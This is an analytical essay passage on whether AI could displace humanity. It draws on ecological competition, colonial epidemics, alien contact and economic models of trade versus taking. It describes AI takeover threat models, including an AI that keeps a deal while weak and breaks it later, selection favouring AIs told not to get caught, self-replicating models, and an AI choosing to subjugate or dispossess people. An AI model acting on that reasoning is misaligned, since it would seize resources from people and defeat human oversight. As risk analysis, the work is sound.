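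A competitor that was only our equal would not displace humanity by chance today. It would have to be better than us at getting something we need. Estimates of the Neanderthal population range from 5,000 to 70,000. In Kolodny and Feldman's model, the number of times each territory changes hands before the replacement is complete rises roughly in proportion to the number of bands, so replacing eight billion people would take more than 100,000 times as long as replacing the Neanderthals.

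### AI as an invasive species

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* that AI could be such a competitor. They compare AI systems to invasive species, because companies have "explicitly designed" these systems to occupy our niche by doing what people do. A native species that faces an invader with large advantages usually ends up in a smaller role, if it survives. They also discuss the hope that people and AI systems might strike a bargain, as people do with each other and as some species do in effect. A predator, for instance, would lose its food if it hunted its prey to extinction. They think this comparison fits AI less well, because predators and prey occupy different niches.

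They add that bargains depend on a balance of power. Two countries with nuclear weapons can keep the peace because each expects to be destroyed if it attacks. If one found a near-certain way to win, the other's threat to retaliate would no longer protect it. Similarly, an AI that aims to preserve itself might keep a deal with people while it was too weak to do without one, and break it later.

The comparison uses "niche" loosely. In the competition equations, overlap means needing the same resources, which is different from doing the same work. An AI that writes software does a programmer's job, but it needs electricity, while the programmer needs food. The programmer buys that food with wages, but can still eat after losing the job if savings, a share of the AI's profits or state support replaces the income. An invasive goat, by contrast, eats the food its competitors need.

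Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, focuses more on how AI systems will behave than on what they will need. Natural selection can occur without genes wherever individuals differ, later versions resemble earlier ones and some versions spread faster than others. AI systems meet all three conditions because companies make many models, build new ones from old ones and copy whatever succeeds. Hendrycks imagines one firm that instructs its AI never to break the law and a rival that instructs its AI not to get caught breaking it. The rival's AI can do everything the law-abiding one can and can also profit from breaking the law, so it will tend to win customers and imitators.

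Hendrycks uses "selfish" to mean only that a behaviour helps an agent spread at the expense of others. Male lions kill cubs fathered by other males because the mother is then ready to mate sooner, and this accounts for about a quarter of cub deaths. The lions need not feel any ill will towards the cubs, because a gene for kindness to all cubs would leave fewer copies of itself.

A small advantage is enough if selection continues long enough. Suppose unscrupulous systems make up 1% of all systems, and their number grows 5% faster than the number of others with each round of releases. They would make up half of all systems after about 94 rounds. AI developers can produce new versions much faster than animals breed, and Hendrycks expects that AIs will eventually design their own successors in minutes.

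One objection is that people decide which AIs to build, buy and copy. If fines and lost customers cut the growth of the unscrupulous systems by 10% in each round, their share would fall instead of rising. Hendrycks replies that competition between firms and between armies limits this choice, because less caring AIs will outperform the rest whatever any one developer does. He also points out that selection favors AIs that appear useful as well as those that are useful.

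Whether Hendrycks is right depends largely on who bears the harm. Customers have strong reason to drop an AI that cheats them, but much less reason to drop one that cheats others on their behalf. The law has to prevent that second kind of cheating.

### Models that copy themselves

People would have less say if AI systems could reproduce and evolve without them. In November 2026 the artificial-life researcher Arend Hintze reported experiments on this in *Self-Replicating Language Models*. The AI system Claude Opus 5.5 wrote a 1,791-character text that serves as a genome. The text is a program that trains a tiny language model to output the same text, which a computer can then run again. Mistakes in the output are mutations. Hintze asked nine leading AI models to write such a genome, and five succeeded.

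Hintze then let a population of 100 deliberately poor replicators compete for computing time. Over 16 generations, the share of offspring that were exact copies rose from 5.5% to 92%. In another experiment, the genome carried 100 facts, such as the capital of France, that did not help it reproduce. After 300 steps, the model could correctly answer questions about only 84 of them. This suggests another way AIs could stop caring about people, because a trait can decay without selection against it if nothing maintains it. Developers could prevent this by continuing to test their models for that trait, but nobody would be testing a lineage that had escaped.

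Capable models are a long way from evolving like this. Hintze had a real but small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, teach a newly made copy of itself. After two days on a powerful chip, the copy had recovered about a third of its parent's advantage over guessing on standard tests. Making 100 better copies would take about four and a half years on a single consumer graphics card. A model can copy its own file quickly and exactly, but exact copies have no differences for selection to act on. When Hintze let the copying program make random changes, most changes that had any effect broke it. In 12 populations, the mutants that took over had switched mutation off.

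These results count against the fear that an escaped model would soon evolve into something its makers never intended. They do not affect Hendrycks's main argument, in which companies copy and improve the models. They also do not make competitive exclusion less likely, because the competition equations do not include mutation, and a million identical copies would use as much electricity as a million different ones.

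### How far the needs overlap

Hintze writes that nobody can yet say whether AI shares our niche, although competition for chips and energy has "arguably" begun. The overlap appears modest at first, since AI systems need processors, electricity and cooling, while people need food, clean air and a narrow range of temperatures. People also lived without processors for nearly all of their history. People and machines might therefore seem to fit the example in which both populations persist.

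However, a modest overlap gives only limited protection. In that example, the weaker population survives at 119 when the overlap is 0.4 and the better competitor's carrying capacity is 1,000. If better technology raises that capacity to 1,250, then b₂₁ × M₁ = 0.4 × 1,250 = 500, and the weaker population dies out. At a capacity of 100,000, an overlap of 0.005 would be enough to eliminate it. So even if each machine needed very little of what people need, enough machines could take all of it.

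A better competitor can grow without harming the weaker population if its growth draws on resources the weaker population doesn't use. Suppose that it doubles its capacity to 2,000 by building in space, and that its average member takes half as much from the shared resources as before. The overlap b₂₁ falls to 0.2, so b₂₁ × M₁ is still 400 and the weaker population survives. The danger therefore depends on the machines' total use of land, energy and a habitable climate, which their number and superiority don't determine.

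For now, people control how far AI expands, because someone has to pay for the chips, power stations and land it needs. No native species ever had such control over an invader. When people brought goats to islands, the native animals lost their food. With AI, humans are both introducing the competitor and running the risk, so they have more reason to be cautious than people who introduced animals to islands. That reason is weaker if the people who profit from a new data centre are not the ones who pay more for electricity or lose their fields.

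## Harm caused by contact between unequal societies

Newcomers can devastate a society with the diseases they carry, even if they take nothing from it. They usually bring other dangers too, such as roads and settlers that take land. A society that has lost its land and many of its people may be unable to feed itself or keep its institutions going.

### How an epidemic ruins a small society

The effect of measles depends on a society's size. A city of more than 250,000 people always has some cases, so most people catch it young and are immune as adults. In an isolated village, it infects nearly everyone and disappears once there is no one left to infect. By the time it returns, the survivors may have died of old age, and hardly anyone is immune. Walker, Sattenspiel and Hill (2015), in *Mortality from contact-related epidemics among indigenous populations in Greater Amazonia*, add that when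 people of all ages fall ill at once, food runs short and children go without care. Infants and old people die most often, so a society may also lose the elders who lead its ceremonies and settle its disputes.

In records of 117 epidemics in 59 Amazonian societies between 1875 and 2008, the median epidemic killed 18% of the population within a year, and the worst killed 97%. Death rates fell over time. A model based on these records gives a death rate of 24% for a contact in 1963 and 10% for one in 2015, although the records include only four epidemics after 2000.

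Hill arrived within weeks of several first contacts and concluded that doctors who stay on site and also provide food can prevent nearly all the deaths. When a band of 25 Aché in Paraguay made contact in 1978, missionaries and anthropologists gave them antibiotics and food, and only one died. Missionaries in Peru looked after the newly contacted Yora for up to six months, but dozens of Yora died within a few weeks after the missionaries went on leave. The missionaries meant well but could protect the Yora only while they were there.

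### The Americas after 1492

Nobody counted the people of the Americas before Europeans arrived. Mexico's first full census came in 1568, almost 50 years after the Spanish landed. Researchers have to estimate the earlier population from tribute records, reports of army sizes, numbers of houses and other remains. Their estimates for Mexico alone range from under 3 million to over 52 million.

Koch, Brierley and colleagues (2019), in *Earth system impacts of the European arrival and Great Dying*, combined 119 published population estimates covering seven regions of the Americas. They summed every combination of one estimate per region, which gave about 2 × 10²⁸ totals. The median was 60.5 million people in 1492, and half the totals lay between 44.8 and 78.2 million. For 1600 they used the median of earlier estimates, 6 million, which implies a decline of 54.5 million, or 90%.

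Koch and colleagues' range for the loss, 87–92%, is too narrow because it reflects only the uncertainty about the population in 1492. They kept the later figure fixed at 6 million, but other researchers have put the surviving population as high as 14.4 million. That would make the loss 76%, or 68% if the 1492 population was only 44.8 million. Koch and colleagues found only seven regional figures for the period after the epidemics, and none for Amazonia. They also gave every estimate for 1492 equal weight, whatever its quality.

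Evidence from the better-studied places supports a very high estimate of population loss. Central Mexico may have lost 87% of its people within 50 years, and archaeologists found the same loss over a century in the Jemez province of what is now the south-western United States. Evidence from lake sediments is less clear. A smaller farming population should have burned less forest, and 12 of 24 charcoal records do show less burning in the 1500s, but Koch and colleagues attribute only six of those declines to the loss of people.

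The Black Death, a single disease, killed 30–50% of Europeans. The Americas suffered at least eight new diseases, including smallpox, measles and influenza. If eight diseases in turn each kill 30% of the people still alive, 0.7⁸, or about 6%, survive. Most of the diseases had come from farm animals. People in the Americas kept few such animals, so they had few comparable diseases to pass to Europeans.

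### Separating disease from conquest

Smallpox fits the four premises poorly. The Europeans who brought it had no project that required the deaths it caused, and those who wanted labour or tribute were worse off for them. Indifference had little effect on the first infections, because a visitor who cared deeply about the local people but knew nothing about infection would also have spread the disease.

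War, enslavement and forced relocation were deliberate. Some of this violence was hostile, and much of it was exploitative. Slave owners wanted their victims' labor, much as hunters wanted the sea mink's fur.

Koch and colleagues attribute most of the deaths to epidemics, but they do not estimate a share for each cause. It may be impossible to separate the causes cleanly, because hunger and forced labour make an infection more likely to kill. Epidemics often spread ahead of the explorers, so many people must have died without meeting a European. Disease could therefore have caused a catastrophe without conquest.

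Disease explains the initial deaths better than it explains the lack of recovery. In the Amazonian societies that Walker, Sattenspiel and Hill studied, the surviving populations were growing by nearly 4% a year within a decade of contact. At that rate, a people that had lost nine-tenths of its members would regain its former size in about 59 years. In much of the Americas, however, the decline lasted more than a century. New diseases kept arriving, but colonists also took the land and labour a recovering population would have needed.

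### Peoples who avoid contact

Some societies still refuse contact. Survival International, which campaigns for Indigenous rights, counts at least 196 of them in ten countries, with 95% in the Amazon (*Uncontacted Indigenous Peoples*, 2025). It considers a people uncontacted if that people avoids outsiders and has no permanent relationship with them. These peoples know that a stronger group exists, and many keep away because of earlier violence.

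According to Survival, logging threatens nearly 65% of the groups, mining more than 40%, drug gangs more than 30% and agribusiness more than 20%. Most of these outsiders want timber, minerals or land and have no interest in the inhabitants. Missionaries, who are trying to reach more than one group in six, instead want to save the inhabitants.

Survival compiled its count fairly carefully, but the count mixes two units. Survival listed a group only if it had direct accounts from at least two sources or evidence that a government had verified. In Brazil, which has 124 of the 196, it counts each group separately, including eight groups of Yanomami. Elsewhere it counts whole peoples, so as many as five Yanomami groups in Venezuela count as one. Counting groups everywhere would give a higher total.

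Survival also warns that almost half the groups could be wiped out within ten years if nothing changes. This judgement is based on interviews, field visits and government records, and is much less certain than the count. Nobody can take a census of people who hide, so there are no reliable death rates to test the warning against.

Its statement that disease typically kills more than 80% of a newly contacted people in the Brazilian Amazon also needs care. The median epidemic kills 18%, so it would take eight of them to kill 80%. Losses on that scale have happened. *The Articulation of the Indigenous Peoples of Brazil* lists several, including the death of 90% of the Nambikwara between 1948 and 1956. But all its twentieth-century examples date from before 1963, so they are a poor guide to a contact that doctors have prepared for.

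Loss of land can force a people out of isolation. About 20 isolated Awá came out of the Brazilian forest in search of food in November 2026, according to Outlook India's *From Hunting In Forests To Seeking Food* (2026). Rao's *Uncontacted Indigenous tribe makes a rare request for food* (2026) gives habitat destruction as the likely reason. A year earlier, a member of the neighbouring Guajajara people had told Survival that the Awá had "almost no food" because loggers were closing in.

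### Whether isolation protects them

Brazil adopted a policy of no contact in the late 1980s, at the urging of government agents who had seen the results of forced contact. In *Are Isolated Indigenous Populations Headed toward Extinction?*, Walker, Kesler and Hill (2016) used satellite images to track the villages and gardens of eight isolated groups in South America for 10 to 14 years. Only one group, of about 400 people, was both large and growing. The researchers estimated that each of the others had fewer than 120 members.

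They called the policy "misguided" and recommended contact with groups that are not growing, provided that a well-equipped medical team can stay for a long time. Their best argument is that most of the deaths came before peaceful contact, when gunmen and disease reached these peoples but doctors did not. Indigenous peoples in twentieth-century Brazil had, on average, once been more than five times larger than they were at their first lasting peaceful contact.

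Walker, Flinn and colleagues (2023), in *Remote sensing evidence for population growth of isolated indigenous societies in Amazonia*, studied a large isolated group in the Brazilian state of Acre, which they estimate at 500 to 1,000 people. The area the group clears has grown by 17% a year since 2015. Its population can't be growing that fast, and steel axes may account for much of the increase, but the group does seem to be thriving. Walker and colleagues take this as tentative support for leaving such groups alone. But for a group of only a few dozen people with miners nearby, both isolation and contact are dangerous.

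The two sides also disagree about what isolated people want. In the 2016 study, Walker and his co-authors report that everyone interviewed after contact said they had stayed away mostly out of fear, and that they wanted steel tools and trade. Survival replies that wanting a machete is different from wanting lasting contact. The interviews are also biased, because nobody can interview the people who still refuse contact.

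Some groups trade in ways that limit contact. The Huni Kuin in Brazil trade with isolated groups without meeting them, by leaving tools, metal pans and bananas in a house built for the purpose. On the Indian island of Great Nicobar, the few Shompen who trade with outsiders wait in separate houses afterwards until they are confident they have brought back no disease. The Indian government plans a port and city there for 650,000 settlers, which would make this quarantine impossible.

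### Hawking's comparison with Columbus

Stephen Hawking warned in a 2010 television documentary that if aliens visited, the result would be much as when Columbus landed, which "didn't turn out well for the Native Americans" (Heussner 2010, *Stephen Hawking*). He imagined nomads who would exploit us, looking to "conquer and colonize" planets for their materials. In 2015 he suggested instead that a far more advanced civilisation might be indifferent to us, valuing us no more than we value bacteria.

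Live Science's *Stephen Hawking* includes both Hawking's remarks and a reply by the astronomer Jill Tarter, who argued that aliens able to reach the earth would not need slaves, food or other planets. Her argument is a reasonable answer to the fear of conquest, but it does not cover accidental harm like the spread of smallpox, which killed people whether or not Europeans needed anything from them.

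*Would Contact with Extraterrestrials Benefit or Harm Humanity?* (Baum, Haqq-Misra and Domagal-Goldman, 2011) treats accidental harm as a separate class. Visitors might bring a disease or an invasive species, or crush us during an unrelated manoeuvre. A well-meaning civilisation might lose control of an AI, a swarm of self-copying probes or a physics experiment. A message could also do harm if it carried a computer virus or biological details that people turned into a weapon. Even friendly aliens might demoralise humanity so badly that societies collapsed.

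Baum and colleagues give no probabilities, and they warn that a long list of harmful scenarios does not make harm likely. Alien microbes, for example, might be too different from life on Earth to infect anything here. They also doubt that we will meet a civilisation that grows exponentially, because it would probably have spread through the galaxy already and we would have noticed it.

They divide harm into intended and unintended, but harm they class as intended need not be hostile. It includes the case where a civilisation uses up the earth's resources and destroys us "if we got in its way". Such a civilisation could be entirely indifferent to us, like the engineers who flood the anthill.

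Columbus's arrival in the Americas is a poor model for contact with aliens by radio. A reply from a planet 50 light years away would arrive a century after our message and bring no germs or settlers, so the only remaining danger would be harmful information. The fear of demoralisation rests on the fate of human societies that met more technically advanced ones. Those societies also suffered epidemics and lost their land, so their collapse is weak evidence that new ideas alone could destroy a society.

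### Whether to send messages

The practical dispute is over whether to deliberately send signals to other stars, known as METI (messaging extraterrestrial intelligence). One critic quoted by NASA Watch compares it to shouting in a forest before you know whether there are tigers. Douglas Vakoch, the president of METI International, replies that anyone who searches for alien signals has in effect already accepted sending them, because once a search succeeded, nobody could stop people all over the world from answering. He is probably right that nobody could stop them, but people answering a signal would at least know that someone was there and might have learned something about the sender, while people who transmit first would have neither advantage.

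Supporters of messaging also argue that a century of radio and television has already revealed the earth's presence. Baum and colleagues agree that these signals may have alerted any nearby civilisation. The scientist and novelist David Brin disputes this in Cato Unbound's *Trust Me, I Know Exactly What's Out There!* (2014), arguing that even a very advanced species would need an enormous, dedicated effort to pick up such weak signals. If he is right, a powerful beam aimed at one star adds a real risk; otherwise, silence offers little protection, though the listeners might still be unfriendly.

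*Policy options for the radio detectability of Earth* (2018) proposes "preliminary neutrality", under which people would both listen and transmit until either succeeded. Baum and colleagues are more cautious and would begin with simple mathematics, leaving out human biology. Their advice has few drawbacks, and nobody can take back a signal after sending it.

### Talk, trade and moral argument

People in the Americas and Europe could learn each other's languages, trade and argue about right and wrong. This did not prevent the catastrophe, and trade helped spread it by carrying epidemics along the main routes. Moral argument has since had some effect, including Brazil's no-contact policy. In 2023 Sonia Guajajara, an activist from the territory that the Guajajara share with isolated Awá, became Brazil's first minister for Indigenous peoples.

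The law is poorly enforced. In the same territory, Guajajara volunteers have had to shut down 70 of 72 illegal logging roads themselves, and six volunteers have been killed. A stronger society may include both people who want to protect the weaker one and people who want its timber, so persuading its government does not protect anyone from loggers who ignore it. Refusing contact also works only if outsiders respect the refusal. Unlike any Amazonian society, people today can avoid creating the stronger group at all by refusing to build superintelligence.

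Superior capability helped Europeans cross the ocean, win wars and keep the land. Their immunity came instead from long exposure to diseases that began in farm animals. Later gains in capability made contact safer, because outsiders had vaccines and antibiotics and sometimes stayed long enough to use them.

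## When the stronger group gains more by trading than by taking

Trade did not save the peoples of the Americas, but some economists think it could protect people from a superintelligence that is indifferent to them. A common reply is that people do not trade with ants. Katja Grace argues in *We Don't Trade with Ants* (2023) that the reason has little to do with how weak ants are.

Grace, who works at AI Impacts, lists jobs that ants could do for us. They could clean the insides of pipes and the outsides of tall buildings, drive other insects off crops, check walls for leaks and leave our houses before we poison them. Nobody can get these services by force, because conquering an anthill yields only dead ants, some dirt and a little food.

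The ants' wages would be low. An ant eats about 2 milligrams a day, so a million ants could live on 2 kilograms of sugar a day, which costs around $3. Grace raises this to $5 because the ants would need a reason to give up foraging. A human cleaner in the United States costs about $35 an hour. Meat ants can strip a 1.5-kilogram carcass in about three weeks, or 70 grams a day, which is more than the crumbs Grace guesses a small cafeteria drops (less than 50 grams a day).

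These guesses are not quite consistent, because a colony that eats 2 kilograms a day could not live on 70 grams. The ants at the carcass probably numbered far fewer than a million. But a smaller colony would also need less sugar, so with corrected figures, even less sugar would be needed in exchange for the ants' labour.

Grace concludes that we don't trade with ants because we can't talk to them. We can't tell them what we want or promise them payment, and an ant may not remember a bargain for five minutes. AI systems can talk to people, and even a crude message such as "go over there and we won't kill you" would be useful to both sides.

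Grace concedes that being able to talk may not always be enough to sustain trade. Ants can do many things that people can't, whereas AI may eventually do everything that people can. People would then be less useful to AI than ants could be to people. They could still offer to move out of the way, but a stronger group would pay no more for that than it would cost to remove them by force, and this cost falls as the group gets stronger. People who move may also be in the way again later.

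### Comparative advantage

Comparative advantage, an idea from the economist David Ricardo, is a more general reason to expect trade between unequal parties. Two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. Yudkowsky illustrates this with two imaginary countries that make hot dogs and buns.

| | Hours to make 10 hot dogs | Hours to make 15 buns |
|---|---|---|
| Freedonia | 6 | 4 |
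| Sylvania | 10 | 10 |

Each country wants 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. Without trade, Freedonia has to work 26 hours and Sylvania 50. Suppose instead that Freedonia makes 60 buns and 15 hot dogs, Sylvania makes 45 hot dogs, and they swap 30 of Freedonia's buns for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs. Each still gets 30 of both, but Freedonia works 25 hours and Sylvania 45.

Both gain from trade because they give up different numbers of buns to make a hot dog. In the time each needs to make one hot dog, Freedonia could make 2.25 buns and Sylvania 1.5. If they trade two buns for each hot dog, Freedonia gives up fewer buns than it would by making the hot dog itself, and Sylvania gets more buns than it could have made in the same time.

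Ricardo's example of England and Portugal trading cloth and wine compares trade with being left alone, so the Portuguese could refuse a bad bargain and support themselves. Sherrinford (2024), in *Why comparative advantage does not help horses*, imagines an evil twin of Ricardo, in whose example the dictator of England conquers Portugal and orders the Portuguese to make whatever suits him. Their alternative is death. The dictator still has reason to give each country the work at which it has a comparative advantage, so total output rises just as it does with trade, but the Portuguese get only what he chooses to leave them.

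The arithmetic also assumes that the Sylvanians stay alive however little they earn, and that dealing with them costs nothing. One reader of Sherrinford's post asked at what price you should let a toddler cook dinner with your expensive ingredients. The supervision and wasted ingredients could cost more than the toddler's help is worth.

### What taking has to cost

An indifferent group that is able to take what it wants will compare trading with taking. Let V be what the weaker group's resources are worth in the stronger group's own hands, K the cost of taking them, and T the stronger group's gain from trade, all added up over the future. The stronger group trades only if

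T ≥ V − K.

Suppose that people's land, energy and materials are worth 100 to a group of machines, and that trading with people is worth 10. The machines will trade only if taking everything would cost them at least 90. If it would cost 60, taking leaves them with 40, four times what they would get from trade. (In the notation used earlier, G is 100 and C is K + T, because a group that destroys its trading partner also loses the trade.)

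As Sherrinford points out, a conqueror sometimes takes both the land and the labour. If the machines could force people to do work worth 6, taking would bring in 106, and it would have to cost at least 96 to make trade the better choice.

Greater capability changes all three numbers. Better technology raises V by getting more out of the same land and sunlight, and better weapons lower K. The gain from trade may rise for a while as people learn to supply what the machines need, but it falls once the machines can make those things themselves. Yudkowsky thinks something similar happened in the Americas. Europeans could have grown richer by trading with the people there, but those people's labour was not necessarily worth more to the Europeans than the land.

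### What happened to working horses

A worker can have a comparative advantage and still produce less value than others could get from the food, land and energy it needs to stay alive. American farm horses are the usual example. The number of horses and mules on farms peaked at 26.7 million in 1918, according to *Reshaping the Landscape* (Olmstead and Rhode, 2001), and had fallen below 3 million by 1960. Farmers still wanted pulling power, and in 1960 they had over four and a half times as much as in 1910 for roughly the same area of crops, but tractors supplied 97% of it.

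A grown farm horse ate the crop of about three acres a year. In 1915, the peak year, horses and mules in the United States ate the crop of 93 million acres. By 1960 they needed only 5 million, and farmers used the rest to grow food and fibre for people. Suppose a tractor could do a horse's yearly work using fuel and repairs worth one acre's crop. A farmer would then give at most one acre's crop for the horse's work, which is too little to feed a horse that eats the crop of three.

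Tractors took decades to replace horses and mules. In 1940 about four-fifths of the farms with a tractor also kept horses or mules. Csorba's report for the US Department of Agriculture, *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms* (1959), found that farmers in 1956 still used the animals for light work such as planting, which is presumably where their comparative advantage lay. But the animals had to be fed every day, and two-thirds of the farms that used them did so on fewer than ten days that year.

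By the 1950s, pet food was a more common use for horses than the glue Yudkowsky mentions. According to Csorba, plants that made animal food took 6% of the horses and mules that disappeared from farms in 1940 and 49% in 1956. The yearly figures add up to about 3.4 million animals between 1940 and 1958, or 30% of the fall in numbers. Much of the rest probably happened because farmers didn't breed replacements. A population can therefore lose most of its members even if nobody sets out to kill most of them.

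The number of horses in America had recovered to 5.3 million by 1999, almost all kept for recreation. This happened because people enjoy horses, but machines might not get similar enjoyment from keeping humans around.

The economist Maxwell Tabarrok argued in *AGI Will Not Make Labor Worthless* that human work would keep its value. In a later post, *What About The Horses?* (2025), Tabarrok replied to the comparison between people and horses by pointing to three differences. Engines could replace horses completely, while AI is an imperfect substitute for people. People, unlike horses, can use new machines to become more productive. People also own the AIs and will spend the profits on things that other people make.

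The first difference may disappear as AI improves. The second helps only while a person with a machine does better than the machine alone. Ownership is the most important difference, because horses owned nothing. But it protects people only if the AIs, or someone able to control them, respect it.

### Thompson's four games

The economist Henry Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, argues that even an indifferent superintelligence would usually not take everything. In Thompson's model, an AI wants to make paperclips and needs zinc, which people own. The model has four versions, each with people in a weaker position than in the one before.

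| Situation | Results for the AI, from best to worst | When the AI holds back | What people get |
|---|---|---|---|
| People can punish theft | Stealing unpunished; trading; stealing and being punished | If punishing costs people less than the theft does | Fair trade |
| The AI is too strong to punish but has rivals | Stealing everything; skimming; taking what is left after people flee; trading | If it is patient enough | A partial loss in every round |
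| The AI has no rivals | Stealing everything; taxing; taking the little that robbed people still make; trading | If it is patient enough | A partial loss in every round, with no way out |
| The AI has only one chance to take | Stealing a large output; trading; ignoring people; stealing a tiny output | If people make only what they need themselves | Fair trade if the AI is patient enough to pay first; otherwise bare subsistence |

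In the first version, suppose the AI gains 100 by stealing if it goes unpunished, loses 50 overall if it is punished, and gains 30 by buying. People lose 20 if they let a theft go. If they would lose 15 by punishing the AI, they will punish it, and the AI foresees this and buys the zinc. If they would lose 25, they let the theft go, so the AI steals. The punishment could be a fine or a cut in electricity or computing power. A law that also protected the AI's own property might make trade even more attractive. Thompson notes that the same reasoning covers pollution, so it also applies to harm done as a side effect.

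In the second version, the AI is too strong to punish, but equally strong AIs control the neighbouring areas. The game repeats without end. If the AI takes everything, people move part of their production to a rival that takes less. The AI can also skim, taking some of the zinc but leaving enough that people stay.

Let S be what the AI gets in one round from taking everything, T what it gets from skimming, and s what it gets in each later round after people have fled. (This T is income from theft, unlike the gain from trade above.) The discount factor δ measures patience. It is what one unit of income in the next round is worth to the AI now, and it lies between 0 and 1. Skimming for ever is worth T/(1 − δ), while taking everything is worth S + δs/(1 − δ). The AI therefore skims if

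δ ≥ (S − T)/(S − s).

With S = 100, T = 40 and s = 10, the AI skims if δ is at least 0.67. When δ is 0.9, skimming is worth 400 and taking everything is worth 190. When δ is 0.5, skimming is worth 80 and taking everything is worth 110, so the AI takes everything and people flee.

In the third version, people have nowhere to flee. The formula stays the same, but s is now low because people who have lost everything have little reason to make more zinc. Thompson takes this idea from the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that a ruler secure enough to tax people for years has a stake in what they produce. Such an AI subjugates people but lets them survive, taxing them instead of taking everything they have. It might even commit to a fixed tax so that people dare to produce more. Thompson applies the same logic to slavery, where a patient owner would give slaves food, medical care and education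 as far as this raised their output.

Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient, because a digital mind has no natural lifespan and can be backed up. But an AI that expected its makers or a rival to replace it next year would have little reason to wait, even if backups of it survived.

In the last version, the AI has only one chance to take anything, perhaps because many AIs have weak control over the same people, so it gains nothing from preserving their future output. Thompson's answer comes from the economist Peter Leeson's research on bandits in precolonial west central Africa. The AI can't steal what people haven't made yet, so people make only enough for themselves and offer to make more if the AI pays first.

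The AI then compares buying with ignoring people and using its time elsewhere, which is worth I. Buying would be worth E if the zinc came immediately, but the AI must wait for it, so buying is worth only βE, where β measures the AI's patience over the wait. It pays in advance if β ≥ I/E. If E is 50 and I is 40, β must be at least 0.8.

In this version, the game ends as soon as people deliver the zinc, but in reality the AI could then take back whatever it had paid. People would have to ask for something they could use up before the AI could take it back, such as food or medical treatment.

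Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if three conditions hold together: people can't credibly punish the AI, they can't escape it, and it is impatient. Thompson therefore argues that an AI built to care only about the short term would be more likely to take everything at once if it became powerful. Some researchers want to build such AIs because they would have less reason to seek power.

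### Whether people make anything the machines need

All four versions assume that people make something the AI can't get with fewer resources without them. Thompson defends this assumption with comparative advantage. A superintelligence might be better than people at making zinc, but its computing power might be worth far more if used to design tiny machines or travel between stars. It would then gain more by leaving the zinc to people.

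This defence leaves out a third choice. A superintelligence can build simpler machines to run a mine instead of using its best computers. Yudkowsky compares this to a billionaire who wants a biscuit. The billionaire may get more than $77 worth of pleasure from it, but he won't pay you $77 if he can buy one for less elsewhere.

Adding this choice to Thompson's model changes its conclusion. Suppose that after taking people's mines and farmland, the AI can run them with its own machines and earn R in every later round. Then R replaces s in the formula, and the AI spares people only if

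δ ≥ (S − T)/(S − R).

If R is 60 and the tax is still 40, the right-hand side is 60/40, or 1.5. δ is always below 1, so no AI is that patient. At a δ of 0.9, taxing people is worth 400 to the AI and replacing them is worth 640. Patience now makes things worse for people, because a patient AI gives more weight to the 20 it would lose in every later round by leaving them in place. If machines can replace people this profitably, even a patient AI would choose the worst outcome for them.

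Payment in advance fails for the same reason. People's threat to stop producing matters only to an AI that needs what they produce, and even people living at bare subsistence occupy land.

Thompson briefly considers an AI that supplies itself with everything it needs but harms people, for example by polluting. He notes that people might pay it to pollute less, and that the greater the harm, the harder they would try to find a way to pay. But trying harder does not give them anything to pay with if the AI can already get everything it needs more easily without them.

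Cai, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless*, model a world in which trade between strong and weak stops altogether. A fixed amount of money circulates among several agents. Each agent spends its money on its own products or others' products, and cares only about its average benefit over the very long run.

With two agents, trade happens only if each gets at least twice as much benefit from a dollar spent on the other's products as from a dollar spent on its own. If both spend everything on each other's products, each holds half the money on average. An agent that stopped buying while the other kept buying would end up with all the money. So each agent will trade only if spending half the money on the other's products benefits it at least as much as spending all the money on its own.

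The paper then considers two powerful AIs and two people, and assumes that a dollar spent on either AI's products always brings the buyer more than a dollar spent on either person's. The AIs therefore never buy from the people, and the people don't buy from the AIs because the money would never come back to them. The people get no benefit from the AIs, however capable the AIs are.

The model leaves out comparative advantage, so its results don't refute it. Each seller offers a fixed benefit per dollar, so a person can't cut prices or specialise in one kind of product. Cai and colleagues plan to add different kinds of product in later work.

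The people in the model are also no worse off than before the AIs arrived, because the AIs can't take anything from them, but real machines might be able to. Machines that buy nothing from people lose no trade by taking people's resources, so in the earlier example taking would have to cost the full 100 to deter them.

### Wages and land after human-level AI

Economists have also studied what would happen to wages if AI respected property and competed with human workers in an ordinary market. Pascual Restrepo's *We Won't be Missed* (2025) assumes that artificial general intelligence (AGI) can do all economically valuable work, given enough computing power, and that the supply of computing power keeps growing.

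Nobody would then pay a worker more than it costs to replace that worker with computing. If the computing needed to reproduce a day of someone's work costs $20, that person can earn at most $20 a day. People may still do some work, perhaps in hospitality or live entertainment, but the same limit applies to their pay.

Restrepo explains why Ricardo's logic doesn't guarantee people any essential work. Suppose AI did half of the essential tasks and people did the other half. The computing devoted to the first half would keep growing while the number of people stayed the same, so the human half would limit the growth of the whole economy. It would therefore be profitable to use computers for those tasks too.

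Workers' share of income shrinks towards zero. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs at most about 10¹⁸ operations a second, and that the world's computers might one day perform 10⁵⁴. Eight billion brains would then make up about one part in 10²⁶ of the total computing power.

Workers can still live well on a tiny share of an enormous economy. Restrepo proves that if labour and computing are the only scarce resources, workers as a group would earn at least as much as before AGI. If they didn't, some of them could withdraw to a zone without AI and produce what they used to. Restrepo acknowledges that the proof fails if production also needs another scarce resource, because workers in the zone would have to compete with the machines for it. For example, they might not be able to afford the land.

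Suppose that a machine can do a person's job with electricity from 50 square metres of solar panels, and that feeding the person takes 1,000 square metres of farmland. An employer will pay the person no more than the cost of the machine plus the rent on 50 square metres. That wage can cover the person's food only if the machine costs at least as much as the rent on the other 950 square metres. It does when land is cheap and machines are expensive. As machines get cheaper and take up more of the land, rents rise and the wage falls below the price of food.

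The economist Anton Korinek describes this as a possible return to an older pattern. In *The Economics of Transformative AI* (2024), he writes that before industrialisation land was the scarce resource and human labour was "not particularly valuable", because the population grew until the land could support no more people. Industry then made labour scarce, and wages rose. If machines can do people's work and people can keep building more machines, labour will no longer be scarce. A paper by Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, quoted in *AI, Innovator Rents and Non-Distortionary Redistribution*, finds that if land becomes the limiting resource, "human real wages fall" and the owners of land and other fixed resources get all the gains.

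Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* puts the chance of wages falling that low at about one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100. These figures are one author's guesses. The post adds that people could still live well if they had other income.

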